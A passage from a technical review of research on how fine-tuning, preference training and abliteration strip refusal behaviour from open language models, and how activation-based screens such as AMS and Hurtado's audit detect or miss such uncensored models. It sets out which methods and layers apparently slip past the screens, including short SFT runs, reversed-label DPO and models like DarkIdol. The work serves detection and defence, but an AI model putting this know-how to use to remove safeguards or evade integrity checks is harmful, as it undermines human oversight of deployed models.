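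Even if the projection of 0.68 is accurate, it is not enough to determine whether the model would fail Hurtado's screen, because the refusal gap compares harmful prompts with harmless ones and the projection covers only the harmful ones. If harmless prompts had zero projection before and after training, ρ would be 0.68 and the model would pass. If their projection started at half the harmful level and stayed there, ρ would be (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.36, and the screen would flag the model. The shift was also largest in the layers Hurtado uses, with a projection of 0.68 at layer 16, compared with 0.77 at layer 8 and 0.74 at layer 24.

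The researchers then penalised any edit that fell within the four refusal directions. With the strongest penalty, the final attack success rate was 7 per cent instead of 41, while the average score on useful tasks fell only from 0.781 to 0.749. This suggests that the shift helped cause the loss of refusals in this set-up. It doesn't show that training which can change every weight would have to remove refusals in the same way.

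### Harmful fine-tuning that left the representation in place

Recognising that a request is harmful and deciding to refuse it may be separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. It compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the template text that marks the end of the user's turn.

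At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that a model had mistakenly answered still lay closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the end of the template, they lay closer to the harmless requests that the model had answered. The first position therefore seems to reflect mainly whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model is about to refuse. In support of this, removing the template lowered the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96 to 59 per cent for Llama-3 and from 100 to 85 per cent for Llama-2.

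The researchers tested the difference causally with a steering experiment. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. When they steered the activations for harmless requests by adding the direction taken at the end of the instruction, the models increasingly replied "Certainly", as if the requests were harmful. When they added the direction taken at the end of the template instead, the models generally still replied "No". On Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

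Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned on between 50 and 400 harmful instructions paired with compliant answers. To see whether this changed the model's assessment of harm, they used the score

Δ = average over layers of [cos(x, μ_harmful) − cos(x, μ_harmless)]

where x is the activation at the end of an instruction and each μ is the average for a group of known examples. A positive score means that the instruction resembles the harmful group more closely. After fine-tuning, the model accepted harmful instructions that it had not seen in training, but their scores hardly changed, even with 400 examples.

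The refusal direction also survived, though slightly weakened. The researchers used activations at the end of the template to calculate a new direction from harmless instructions to harmful ones that the fine-tuned model now accepted. Adding this direction to the activations for other harmless instructions still caused refusals at a high rate, which suggests that training had not removed the internal difference between the two groups. The effect was a little weaker when the model had trained on more examples.

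The way the researchers obtained the compliant answers could have made the change unusually small. They generated the answers by steering the model away from its own refusal direction, so the answers were already in the model's style, and training probably had to adjust the model only a little to make them likely. Training on answers from another model, as in Leong and colleagues' harmful-example attack, might change more of the network.

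A model uncensored by SFT should pass on the separation score, given these results, because harmful and harmless prompts evidently remained distinguishable. DarkIdol's near-normal score would fit this if its maker produced it with SFT. The prediction is weaker for ρ and direction similarity, because a direction can still cause refusal after rotating or shrinking somewhat, and the steering test measures neither change.

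Zhao and colleagues present the harmfulness score as a way to filter dangerous inputs, even in a model that someone has fine-tuned to comply. The score is useful for this because it stays the same when refusal disappears, which also means it can't be used to detect that refusal is gone.

### Losing refusal by accident

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal unintentionally. In *RefusalGuard*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 33 to 40 per cent of harmful requests after LoRA training on school mathematics problems, medical questions or general instructions. That was about half its compliance rate after training on the ten harmful examples. Whoever produced such a model might not know that its refusals had weakened, so a screen that detected the loss would be especially useful.

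In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal direction during ordinary instruction tuning of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They trained each model for ten epochs on a mix of logical reasoning and general dialogue data. At each checkpoint, they recalculated the direction from the last token of malicious and benign instructions and measured its cosine similarity to the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first epoch. The drift generally increased with depth in the Llama models but was greater in the middle layers of Qwen2.

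They suspected that this drift contributed to the loss of safety and tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss. For every token in the example responses, the penalty discouraged changes in the activation's component along the original refusal direction. A mild penalty reduced both the drift and the number of unsafe responses without harming performance on the training task. With a stronger penalty, the model was even safer but learned less.

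The penalty experiment shows that keeping the direction still can help preserve refusal, but a model whose direction has moved does not necessarily refuse less. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found cases where the direction moved and refusals became more common. They used LoRA to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in succession, each with 5,000 examples: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Averaged over all six task orders, however, compliance with 240 harmful HarmBench requests rose from 52 to 69 per cent for Mistral and from 6 to 34 per cent for Llama.

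They also tried two ways of protecting refusal by mixing 500 safety-related prompts into each task. One trained the model on written responses that refused the 350 harmful prompts and answered the 150 harmless ones. The other trained it to match the original model's output scores on the same prompts.

For each version, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured the refusal direction's length and its cosine with the original direction. To see how many of each model's refusals depended on its own direction, they also erased that direction and tested the model on 60 harmful prompts not used to calculate it. The table averages three of the six task orders. The paper does not report ρ, so it is estimated here by multiplying the cosine by the relative length, as the definition of ρ allows for a single layer.

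| Model and training | Refusal rate | Cosine with original | Relative length | Estimated ρ | Refusals lost when direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 72% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 15% | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.53 | −29% |
| Mistral, with written responses | 99% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 19% |
| Mistral, matched to original outputs | 70% | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 32% |
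| Llama, original | 97% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 64% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 65% |
| Llama, with written responses | 100% | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 6% |
| Llama, matched to original outputs | 98% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 71% |

The amount of rotation in a model's refusal direction doesn't indicate whether the model has become less safe. Mistral's direction rotated by almost the same amount in the version that refused 15 per cent of harmful prompts as in the one that refused 99 per cent. Both would fail AMS's cosine limit of 0.8. Llama's direction rotated further in the version that refused everything than in the one that had lost a third of its refusals, and both versions would pass.

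The direction's length is somewhat more informative, since it was shortest in the version of each model that refused least. But the least safe Mistral has an estimated ρ of 0.53, just above Hurtado's flagging threshold of 0.5, and the safest Llama has a slightly lower estimate than the least safe one. These estimates are rough because they multiply averages, cover only one layer per model (12 for Llama and 16 for Mistral), and use harmless prompts with alarming wording instead of Hurtado's matched pairs.

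Fine-tuning can also change how much refusal depends on the direction, as the last column shows. In the Llama trained only on tasks, erasing the direction still removed 65 per cent of the remaining refusals, close to the original's 69 per cent, so the model evidently refused less often but by much the same mechanism. In the Llama trained on written refusals, erasing the direction removed only 6 per cent, and the figure stayed near 6 per cent when the researchers repeated one task order with different random seeds. They caution that another layer or another single direction might account for those refusals, so the result does not prove that refusal had spread over many directions. Mistral's figure is negative because the model refused more often after the direction was erased, but it had refused only about nine of the 60 prompts before, so the change amounts to two or three responses.

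### Which results predict that a screen would fire

None of these studies ran AMS or Hurtado's audit, so the predictions below come from applying the screens' rules to what the researchers measured.

| Study | Training | Where researchers measured | Change | Likely result of an activation screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leong and colleagues, identity attack | 10 examples | Last token, all layers | Separation almost unchanged | Pass |
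| Leong and colleagues, harmful examples | 10 examples | Last token, all layers | Separation falls after layer 19 | Pass on σ, ρ uncertain |
| *RefusalGuard* | 10 harmful examples, up to checkpoint 1,000 | Layers 8 to 24 | Projection falls by 23 to 32% | Uncertain, the best case for a flag |
| Zhao and colleagues | 50 to 400 harmful examples | End of instruction and end of template | Harmfulness score stable, refusal direction slightly weaker | Pass on σ, ρ uncertain |
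| Du and colleagues | Reasoning and dialogue, 10 passes | Last token, all layers | Direction drifts, most in first pass | Possible failure on direction similarity |
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | 15,000 ordinary examples | One layer, last token (Mistral) or fifth from last (Llama) | Cosine 0.74 in Mistral, 0.89 in Llama | Mistral fails on direction similarity, Llama passes |

The studies partly disagree because they measured different things. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score and Leong and colleagues' separation test show whether a model still distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. Du and colleagues measured how far a direction had turned. The two groups of prompts can remain far apart while the direction between them turns, so a model can still distinguish them even when Du and colleagues' method finds a large change.

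The token position at which a screen reads activations also affects whether it can detect SFT. A screen that gives a model a bare request, without the template, reads them at the end of the instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that activations there mainly reflect harmfulness and that fine-tuning barely changed them. With the template, the last token is most closely tied to the decision to refuse. A screen should have a better chance of detecting SFT there, although the refusal direction survived at that position too.

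The amount of training could explain some of the remaining difference. Ordinary tuning on thousands of examples noticeably rotated the refusal direction, whereas tuning on up to 400 harmful examples removed refusals but left a direction that still worked. *RefusalGuard* doesn't fit this pattern because it reports a large shift after only ten examples, but its measurements appear to come from a method that edits activations directly. If rotation mostly reflects how much a model has been trained, a short run meant to uncensor a model could be harder to detect than a long run of ordinary tuning.

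That would be a particular problem for screening by direction similarity. Lowering the cutoff to tolerate ordinary fine-tuning would let through models like the Mistral that refused only 15 per cent of harmful prompts. Keeping it at 0.8 would catch that model but also reject the version that refused 99 per cent.

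## What preference training does to refusal inside the model

To uncensor a model with DPO, someone trains it on harmful requests, each paired with an answer as the preferred response and a refusal as the rejected one. Less is known about what this does inside a model than about what SFT does. Most of the evidence comes from models that researchers trained on preferences for other reasons, often to make them refuse more.

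### One preference pair, worked through

The DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −log logistic(β·k)

k = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)] − [log π(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other response. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The logistic function of z is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a positive constant, set to 0.1.

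Suppose the frozen copy assigns a log probability of −60 to a long answer to a harmful request and −12 to a short refusal. The table shows three models that training could produce.

| | Log probability of answer | Log probability of refusal | k | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | −60 | −12 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Answer rises, refusal falls | −50 | −22 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Only the refusal falls | −60 | −32 | 20 | 0.13 |
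| Both fall | −70 | −42 | 20 | 0.13 |

All three trained models have the same loss, because k measures only how far the gap between the two responses has moved since the start. In the last model, both responses became less likely, and the lost probability went to responses outside the pair. The refusal remains far more probable than this particular answer in every row, so the loss can fall a long way without the preferred response becoming the more likely of the two. The model could still answer the request, since it could word an answer in many other ways.

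The frozen copy contributes only two fixed numbers per pair, so it doesn't keep the model's activations or weights from changing. In the simple model of refusal used for SFT, m = g·h − b, three different changes each lowered m, the log-odds of refusing, from 6 to −1. If the model chooses between one answer and one refusal, k is 7 and the DPO loss is 0.40 in all three cases. As with SFT, only a fall in h, the activation along the refusal direction, would lower Hurtado's refusal gap, ρ.

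But DPO doesn't necessarily stop at a small change. At m = −1, where the model usually answers, the pair still has 66 per cent of its initial influence on the weights, compared with 27 per cent for an SFT example. Raising β to 0.5 would cut the DPO figure to 6 per cent, which is why a larger β tends to keep a model closer to its frozen copy. The learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of steps also limit how far the model moves.

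### Refusal lost to ordinary preference data

DPO can reduce refusal even when nobody intends it to. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from an early pretraining checkpoint. One version was trained on a further 500 million tokens of web text, and another on the same amount of safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of them. Both then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of AI-scored responses.

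After SFT, the web-text branch refused 89.5 per cent of harmful requests and the safety-text branch 88.2 per cent, averaged over three test sets. DPO then reduced these rates by 32.2 and 24.0 percentage points. The researchers repeated the experiment with different preference data, with another small model (Pythia-1B), and with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to arithmetic problems. The table gives the average drop in refusal over three training runs.

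| Model and training after SFT | Points lost, web-text branch | Points lost, safety-text branch |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| OLMo, DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia, DPO on UltraFeedback | 25.3 | 10.5 |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |

Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, yielded only about 20,000 usable pairs. Training on them lasted about 160 steps, compared with 469 for UltraFeedback, which probably explains much of the smaller loss of refusals. The arithmetic results show that the problem isn't specific to DPO. None of these runs rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and Lu and colleagues describe the lost refusals as a side effect.

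The size of the decline depended heavily on the type of request. The web-text branch lost 11.7 points in the main experiment on AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests, compared with 51.9 points on the unsafe prompts from XSTest. A monitor that tested such a model only on direct requests would therefore miss most of the decline.

These were weak models, and the size of the loss may not carry over to the ones people use. Both branches scored about 25 per cent on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of knowledge, which is about what guessing would score. When the researchers started from a nearly finished OLMo checkpoint instead, the web-text branch still refused about 85 per cent of harmful requests after DPO, compared with about 57 per cent in the main experiment. They counted refusals by looking for ten phrases near the start of each response, but a trained classifier gave the same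 result for 97 to 99 per cent of responses.

### How far the model moved

Lu and colleagues also measured how much DPO had changed the network in one run of each OLMo branch. DPO changed a layer's weights by an average of only about 0.17 per cent of their size. This small change is unsurprising, because the learning rate was one-fortieth of the rate they used for SFT. Activations for harmful prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.98 with their values before DPO.

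A cosine of 0.98 means that an activation has shifted by about a fifth of its length, if its length is unchanged. The effect on ρ depends on the direction of the shift. Suppose the gap between harmful and harmless prompts starts at 30 per cent of an activation's length. If harmful prompts moved by 19 per cent directly opposite to the refusal direction and harmless ones stayed still, ρ would fall to about 0.37 and Hurtado's screen would flag the model. If both groups moved in the same direction by the same amount, ρ would stay at 1. Harmless prompts in fact moved almost as far as harmful ones, so some cancellation is plausible, but the published figures don't give the direction of either shift.

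The researchers also measured activations along a refusal direction, but these didn't cleanly separate the branch that had lost more refusals from the one that had lost fewer. The result is discouraging for activation screens, although it comes from a single run and compares two models that had both lost some of their refusals.

Lu and colleagues didn't measure how concentrated the change in the weights was, so its weight energy, E1, is unknown.

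### The refusal direction from one training stage to the next

The Allen Institute published OLMo-2-1B at several stages of training, so researchers can follow the refusal direction from one stage to the next. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) compared the base model with the checkpoints after SFT, after DPO and after a first round of reinforcement learning, and with the final Instruct model. Labunets calculated a direction at every layer of each checkpoint, using 60 harmful prompts from AdvBench and a set of harmless ones.

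The base model rarely refused, and erasing its refusal direction made almost no difference. All four later checkpoints refused nearly all 60 prompts, and their directions were closely aligned with the final model's across layers and had similar lengths. If a screen had used the SFT checkpoint as its reference, ρ and direction similarity would therefore probably have changed little, which would be correct because the later models still refused. These results differ less than they seem to from the losses Lu and colleagues found, since their nearly finished OLMo also refused over 99 per cent of AdvBench prompts after DPO.

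The direction barely turned, but it seems to have become more important to refusal. Erasing it removed substantially fewer refusals from the SFT checkpoint than from the DPO checkpoint or either of the later ones. Labunets cautions that the checkpoints differ in their data and training history as well as their loss, so the comparison can't show that DPO caused the difference. The comparison also covers only one small model, and each direction was tested on the same prompts used to calculate it.

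A larger model shows a similar contrast. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the Llama-3.1-8B base model with two descendants. One is an SFT-only model from the Allen Institute's Tulu 3 project, and the other is Meta's Instruct model, which went through every stage of Meta's training. The base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of both descendants. Erasing each descendant's own refusal direction reduced the share of responses to harmful requests that contained a refusal phrase from 99 to 79 per cent in the Tulu model, and from 98 to 1 per cent in Meta's.

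Erasing the Tulu model's direction from Meta's model left 36 per cent of responses with a refusal phrase. The two directions evidently overlap but aren't interchangeable. However, different organisations trained these models on different data, so, unlike the OLMo checkpoints, they aren't successive stages of one process.

In both families, then, refusal depended less on a single direction in the SFT-only model. If preference training causes the difference, a preference-trained model might be easier to abliterate, and more of its refusal would lie along the direction that a screen checks. But this describes the model before anyone uncensors it, and a later DPO run could still suppress refusal elsewhere in the model.

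### Preference training and SFT on the same base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* by applying different training methods to the same base models. They taught base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse using ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that reason about whether a request is safe, and a preference method called odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO).

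The results are only indirect evidence about DPO, because ORPO compares the odds of the preferred and rejected responses directly and doesn't use a frozen copy of the model. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts built from the safety dataset. Differences between the SFT and ORPO models could therefore come from the prompts as well as the loss.

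Ordinary SFT, reasoning-based SFT and ORPO all moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In every model family, the ordinary SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning-based SFT direction. Adding reasoning to the examples therefore changed the refusal direction more than switching from imitation to preference training did.

Models with similar directions behaved differently. On 2,000 adversarial requests, the SFT models gave unsafe responses to between 35 and 48 per cent, and the ORPO models to between 3 and 22 per cent. The difference was largest in Gemma, at 44 per cent for SFT and 3 per cent for ORPO, yet the cosine between the two models' directions only fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the later layers. Under AMS's cutoff of 0.8, a company that had stored the SFT model as its trusted baseline might reject the much safer ORPO model.

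Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the layers that matter most to refusal by measuring the distance between harmful and harmless prompts at each layer, relative to the overall size of the activations. Under both SFT and ORPO, this distance peaked between layers 22 and 27 in Llama and between layers 22 and 30 in Qwen. Hurtado's middle third ends at about layer 21 in Llama and 24 in Qwen, so it mostly misses the peak.

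They then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts, one layer at a time, to see how much each layer affected the choice between refusing and complying. The effect was greatest in late layers for every method. In Llama, the most influential single component was an attention head in layer 30 after SFT and the feed-forward block in layer 29 after ORPO. Both are outside the range AMS searches, which ends at about layer 26. If an uncensoring run altered mainly these components, neither activation screen would measure the change where it happened.

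### Reversing the preference labels

Labunets studied released models that refused harmful requests, and Nguyen and colleagues trained base models to do so. It is tempting to assume that swapping the preferred and rejected responses would simply undo the changes they observed. For a single training step, there is some truth in this. At the start of DPO, when k is zero, the gradient of the loss is

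−(β/2)·[∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Swapping y⁺ and y⁻ reverses its sign, so with plain gradient descent the first step of an uncensoring run is the exact opposite of the first step of a safety run from the same weights.

A real uncensoring run, though, starts from the weights that safety training produced. Its frozen copy is also that finished model, which refuses, instead of the earlier model that safety training started from. The loss only requires the relative probabilities to change, so the weights don't have to retrace their path. Training could instead add a new push towards answering and leave most of the machinery for refusal in place.

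Research on toxicity suggests that DPO can work this way. In 2024, Andrew Lee and colleagues studied a model trained with DPO to produce less toxic text. According to Du, Li and colleagues, DPO left the vectors that promote toxicity in the model and taught it distributed offsets that bypass them. An uncensoring run that bypassed refusal similarly could leave the refusal direction largely intact, and a widely distributed change would tend to give a low E1. But the training in that study reduced toxic text, and bypassing refusal might work differently.

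There is also evidence that training with reversed labels would reduce activation along the refusal direction. In another experiment on OLMo, Labunets took one tiny SFT step on the first token of a response and measured the change in activations. Steps towards a refusal moved the middle-layer activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards the answers that the model gave after ablation moved them the opposite way. The first step of an uncensoring DPO run combines a step towards an answer with a step away from a refusal, and both should reduce activation along that direction. This would tend to lower ρ, unless activations for harmless prompts fell equally. The experiment covers only isolated steps with the SFT loss, so it can't show whether the reduction would continue over enough steps for a screen to detect it.

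The wording of the refusals could also affect E1, because the updates from different examples add up to a more concentrated change if they all push a matrix's output the same way. Labunets found that the gradients behind these updates were more concentrated when the target refusals all began with the same word than when they began with up to 16 different ones. An uncensoring dataset whose rejected responses all open with the same apology might therefore produce a fairly concentrated change, though the later tokens and the more varied preferred answers would make it less concentrated.

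None of these studies used DPO to make a safe model comply and then measured ρ, E1 or the angle of its refusal direction. Hurtado's check on six fine-tuned Qwen models is closer to a direct test, but six models are too few to answer the question. A better experiment would be to uncensor one copy of a model with SFT and another with DPO, using the same harmful requests, and compare the two once they complied equally often.

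## How the screens performed on models uncensored by other methods

Of the two screens, only AMS has published scores for named models that further training supposedly made compliant. Messenger's main test included three such models. AMS flagged the two from the Dolphin series and passed DarkIdol. Hurtado ran the two-signal audit on many more checkpoints but published very little about how it performed on fine-tunes.

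### AMS on 14 models

Messenger tested seven official chat models, two base models, two abliterated models and three uncensored fine-tunes. They came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and had one to nine billion weights. Each model also received 20 harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, in nine categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm. A simple program sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers.

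The compliance rates appear to count a partial answer as half. With 20 requests, full answers alone could give 95 or 100 per cent, but not DarkIdol's 97. Nineteen full answers and one partial answer would give 97.5, which fits Messenger's remark that DarkIdol complied with 19 of the 20.

The table shows nine of the 14 models, with σ measured on the harmful-content prompts.

| Model | Type | σ | 95% interval | AMS result | Compliance |
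|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Official chat model | 5.67 | 4.03 to 10.30 | Pass | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Official chat model | 4.66 | 2.91 to 7.21 | Pass | 5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Official chat model | 1.39 | 0.95 to 2.74 | Critical | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.69 | 0.76 to 2.70 | Critical | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, abliterated | Abliterated | 3.33 | 1.82 to 5.27 | Warning | 93% |
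| Gemma-2-9b-it, abliterated | Abliterated | 4.54 | 2.53 to 6.61 | Pass | 100% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3) | Uncensored fine-tune | 1.32 | 1.22 to 4.08 | Critical | 95% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4 (Llama 3.1) | Uncensored fine-tune | 1.38 | 0.46 to 2.39 | Critical | 82% |
| DarkIdol 1.2 (Llama 3.1) | Uncensored fine-tune | 5.45 | 2.36 to 6.08 | Pass | 97% |

Six of the 14 models complied with at most 57 per cent of the requests, and all six passed AMS on these prompts. The other eight complied with at least 75 per cent. AMS flagged six of them and missed DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma. Of the five models that Messenger lists as abliterated or uncensored, AMS missed two.

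The screen flagged Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official release that complied with 95 per cent of the requests. The flag was useful, since a company would probably want to know this before deploying the model. But a low σ doesn't prove tampering, because a developer can release a chat model with very little safety training.

Across the 14 models, those with a higher σ tended to comply less (correlation −0.546, p = 0.043). This correlation accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in compliance. With so few models, the estimate is very imprecise, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from −0.83 to −0.02. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

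Most of this relationship comes from differences between types of model. Among the five abliterated and uncensored models, compliance ranged only from 82 to 100 per cent, while σ ranged from 1.32 to 5.45. The relationship is also inconsistent among the official chat models that passed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had the highest σ of any model, at 8.37, but complied with 30 per cent of the requests, six times the rate of Gemma-2-9b-it.

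### How far the scores can be trusted

Because Messenger had set the thresholds using the same 14 models, the paper also includes a leave-one-out test, which classifies each model using thresholds recalculated from the other 13. It classified 10 of the 14 correctly, or 71 per cent (exact 95 per cent confidence interval 42 to 92 per cent). The recalculated pass threshold ranged from 2.97 to 4.55, depending on which model was left out.

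The four errors were on Mistral, DarkIdol and the abliterated versions of Llama and Gemma. The Mistral and Llama results count as errors only because the test compares each result with the model's category, not its behaviour. Mistral did not pass, as its label says it should, and the abliterated Llama was rated critical when its category called for a warning. Both complied with over 90 per cent of the requests, so a strict result was reasonable. DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma were real misses.

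The intervals in the table come from redrawing the 16 prompt pairs at random. Messenger calculated 42 intervals, one for each model on each of the three sets of prompts, and 26 of them include the pass line of 3.5. Even Dolphin 2.9, which AMS rated critical, has an interval that reaches 4.08.

Messenger argues that σ tends to come out too high, because AMS measures separation along a direction calculated from the same prompts, and recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead. On that measure, DarkIdol scores 2.36 and the abliterated Gemma scores 2.53, so both would get a warning, but so would four of the six official chat models that currently pass.

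A cutoff between 2.53 and 2.79 would work better on this sample. It would separate all eight highly compliant models from those six chat models, the lowest of which scores 2.79 at the lower end of its interval. But this pattern was found after the fact in 14 models, and the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so the cutoff would be worth testing on new models before anyone relied on it.

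Compression, a common harmless change, had little effect on AMS scores. In an earlier round of tests, Messenger stored the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight or four bits each, and σ changed by at most 4.4 per cent. Dolphin 2.9 still scored 1.32 at four bits. But the 14 models include no harmless fine-tunes of a chat model, such as one adapted to customer service or medical questions. The test therefore does not measure the false positive rate for the models that a hub would most need to distinguish from uncensored ones.

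### Dolphin began without Meta's safety training

The two Dolphin results may not be evidence that AMS can detect uncensoring by fine-tuning. According to the model card for the newer one, *Dolphin 2.9.4 Llama 3.1 8b*, its makers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model on a dataset from which they had filtered "alignment and bias". They did not start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the model had no refusal training from Meta to remove.

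The base model's σ on the harmful-content prompts was 0.69 and Dolphin 2.9.4's was 1.38, so σ was low before the fine-tuning and seems to have risen slightly during it. AMS correctly identified a model that lacks strong separation between harmful and harmless prompts, but the result is weak evidence of how a chat model's σ changes when someone trains it to comply.

Messenger describes Dolphin as "trained from scratch" in some places and as a fine-tune of a base model in others. The second description fits the model card. The paper also groups Dolphin with base models under the heading "training removal", which makes it sound as though someone took a safe model and removed its safety training.

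Dolphin 2.9 also did badly when Messenger compared it with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the nearest official chat model. The cosine between their directions was 0.38, and Dolphin's σ was 53 per cent lower. If that drop refers to the harmful-content prompts, where Dolphin scored 1.32, the official model must have scored about 2.8, and AMS would have given it a warning. The official model isn't among the 14, so there is no published score to check this against.

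Dolphin would still fail both of AMS's tests if an attacker uploaded it under the name of Meta's chat model, so the tests are useful for catching swapped files.

Two other models might be better evidence. Lexi-Uncensored and LLama-3-8b-Uncensored, listed in an appendix to the paper, scored 1.08 and 1.06 on harmful content and between 2.00 and 2.20 on the other two sets of prompts. Dolphin 2.9 scored above 4 on both of those sets, so these two models had weaker separation overall. If their makers started from a chat model, the scores would suggest that fine-tuning can collapse σ. But Messenger doesn't give a starting checkpoint or a compliance rate for either model, and the main 14-model test doesn't include them.

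### DarkIdol

DarkIdol passed on all three sets of prompts, scoring 5.45 for harmful content, 5.09 for attempts to override instructions and 5.94 for requests a model should refuse. The first preprint on the tool, *AMS* (10 April 2026), reported the pass as unexpected and suggested that either DarkIdol's "uncensored" label was wrong or whatever its maker had done had left the activation geometry intact.

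Less than three weeks later, Google's launch post, *Introducing AMS* (2026), claimed that the geometry collapses when safety training is removed, including by fine-tuning. The post cites the scores of Dolphin and Lexi as support and doesn't mention DarkIdol. Messenger's published paper is more cautious. It adds the 20 harmful requests, almost all of which DarkIdol complied with, and calls models like DarkIdol the main limitation of the approach.

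The behavioural test makes a wrong label unlikely. Meta's original had a compliance rate of 57 per cent, so the difference between the two models is about eight of the 20 requests. DarkIdol's maker reports a similar result in the card for an earlier version, *DarkIdol-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-1.0-Uncensored*, where version 1.2 is said to have refused only one of 520 questions. The maker also recommends a system prompt that encourages compliance, but doesn't say whether the test used it.

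Messenger also tested whether AMS missed DarkIdol because it measured the wrong layer. The tool normally searches layers between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network, so Messenger extended the search to every layer from 20 to 90 per cent. DarkIdol's σ stayed between 4.01 and 5.45, so no layer in that range would have exposed it at the 3.5 cutoff. Dolphin 2.9's σ never rose above 1.4 in the same search.

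Messenger describes DarkIdol's direction as "preserved" and concludes that neither of AMS's tests can detect the model. But the paper gives no cosine between DarkIdol's direction and Meta's, so it is less clear than the paper suggests whether AMS's comparison with a trusted original would have caught DarkIdol. The paper's table of comparisons covers only the two abliterated models and Dolphin 2.9, and its layer-by-layer measurements cover only the abliterated pair.

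The comparison has a second condition, that σ must stay within 20 per cent of the original's. The paper does publish enough to calculate this for DarkIdol:

| Prompts | Meta's original | DarkIdol | Change | Abliterated Llama | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.67 | 5.45 | −4% | 3.33 | −41% |
| Instruction override | 3.78 | 5.09 | +35% | 4.32 | +14% |
| Requests to refuse | 7.87 | 5.94 | −25% | 5.96 | −24% |

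DarkIdol is well within the 20 per cent limit on harmful content but outside it on the other two sets. On the refusal prompts, its score fell by almost exactly as much as the abliterated copy's. Messenger doesn't specify whether a model must stay within the limit on all three sets. If it must, DarkIdol would fail the comparison, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

That wouldn't necessarily make the comparison useful, because an ordinary fine-tune might also change σ by 25 or 35 per cent, and the paper doesn't test any. But it does mean that "undetectable" is too strong a word for DarkIdol on the published evidence. The missing cosine would help settle the matter and should be easy to calculate, because both models are public and AMS takes less than a minute to run.

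### How somebody made DarkIdol

Messenger suggests three methods that could produce a model like DarkIdol and would be consistent with the scores, but did not verify any of them. The first is DPO on pairs that prefer compliance, which would change the model's output scores without rewriting its middle layers. The second is fine-tuning only the last part of the network. The third is training so heavily on following instructions that the model learns to avoid refusal words.

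The descriptions by the maker, aifeifei798, don't support one over the others. They mention only the readjusted "module combination" and, on the card for version 1.0, "extensive modifications" to version 1.2.

Version 1.2 may also be a merge of existing models, a possibility that Messenger doesn't list. This is a guess based on one related model, *llama3-8B-DarkIdol-2.3-Uncensored-32K*. That earlier model in the series is a merge made with the mergekit software and the Model Stock method, according to its card.

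If DarkIdol 1.2 is a merge, some of the models merged into it could be ordinary fine-tunes of Meta's chat model, which might help keep σ close to the original's. The uncensored ones could have been made with SFT, DPO or abliteration. DarkIdol still shows that AMS can pass a model that answers nearly every harmful request, but it can't be counted as a test of DPO, and it may not be a test of fine-tuning either.

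### The abliterated Gemma

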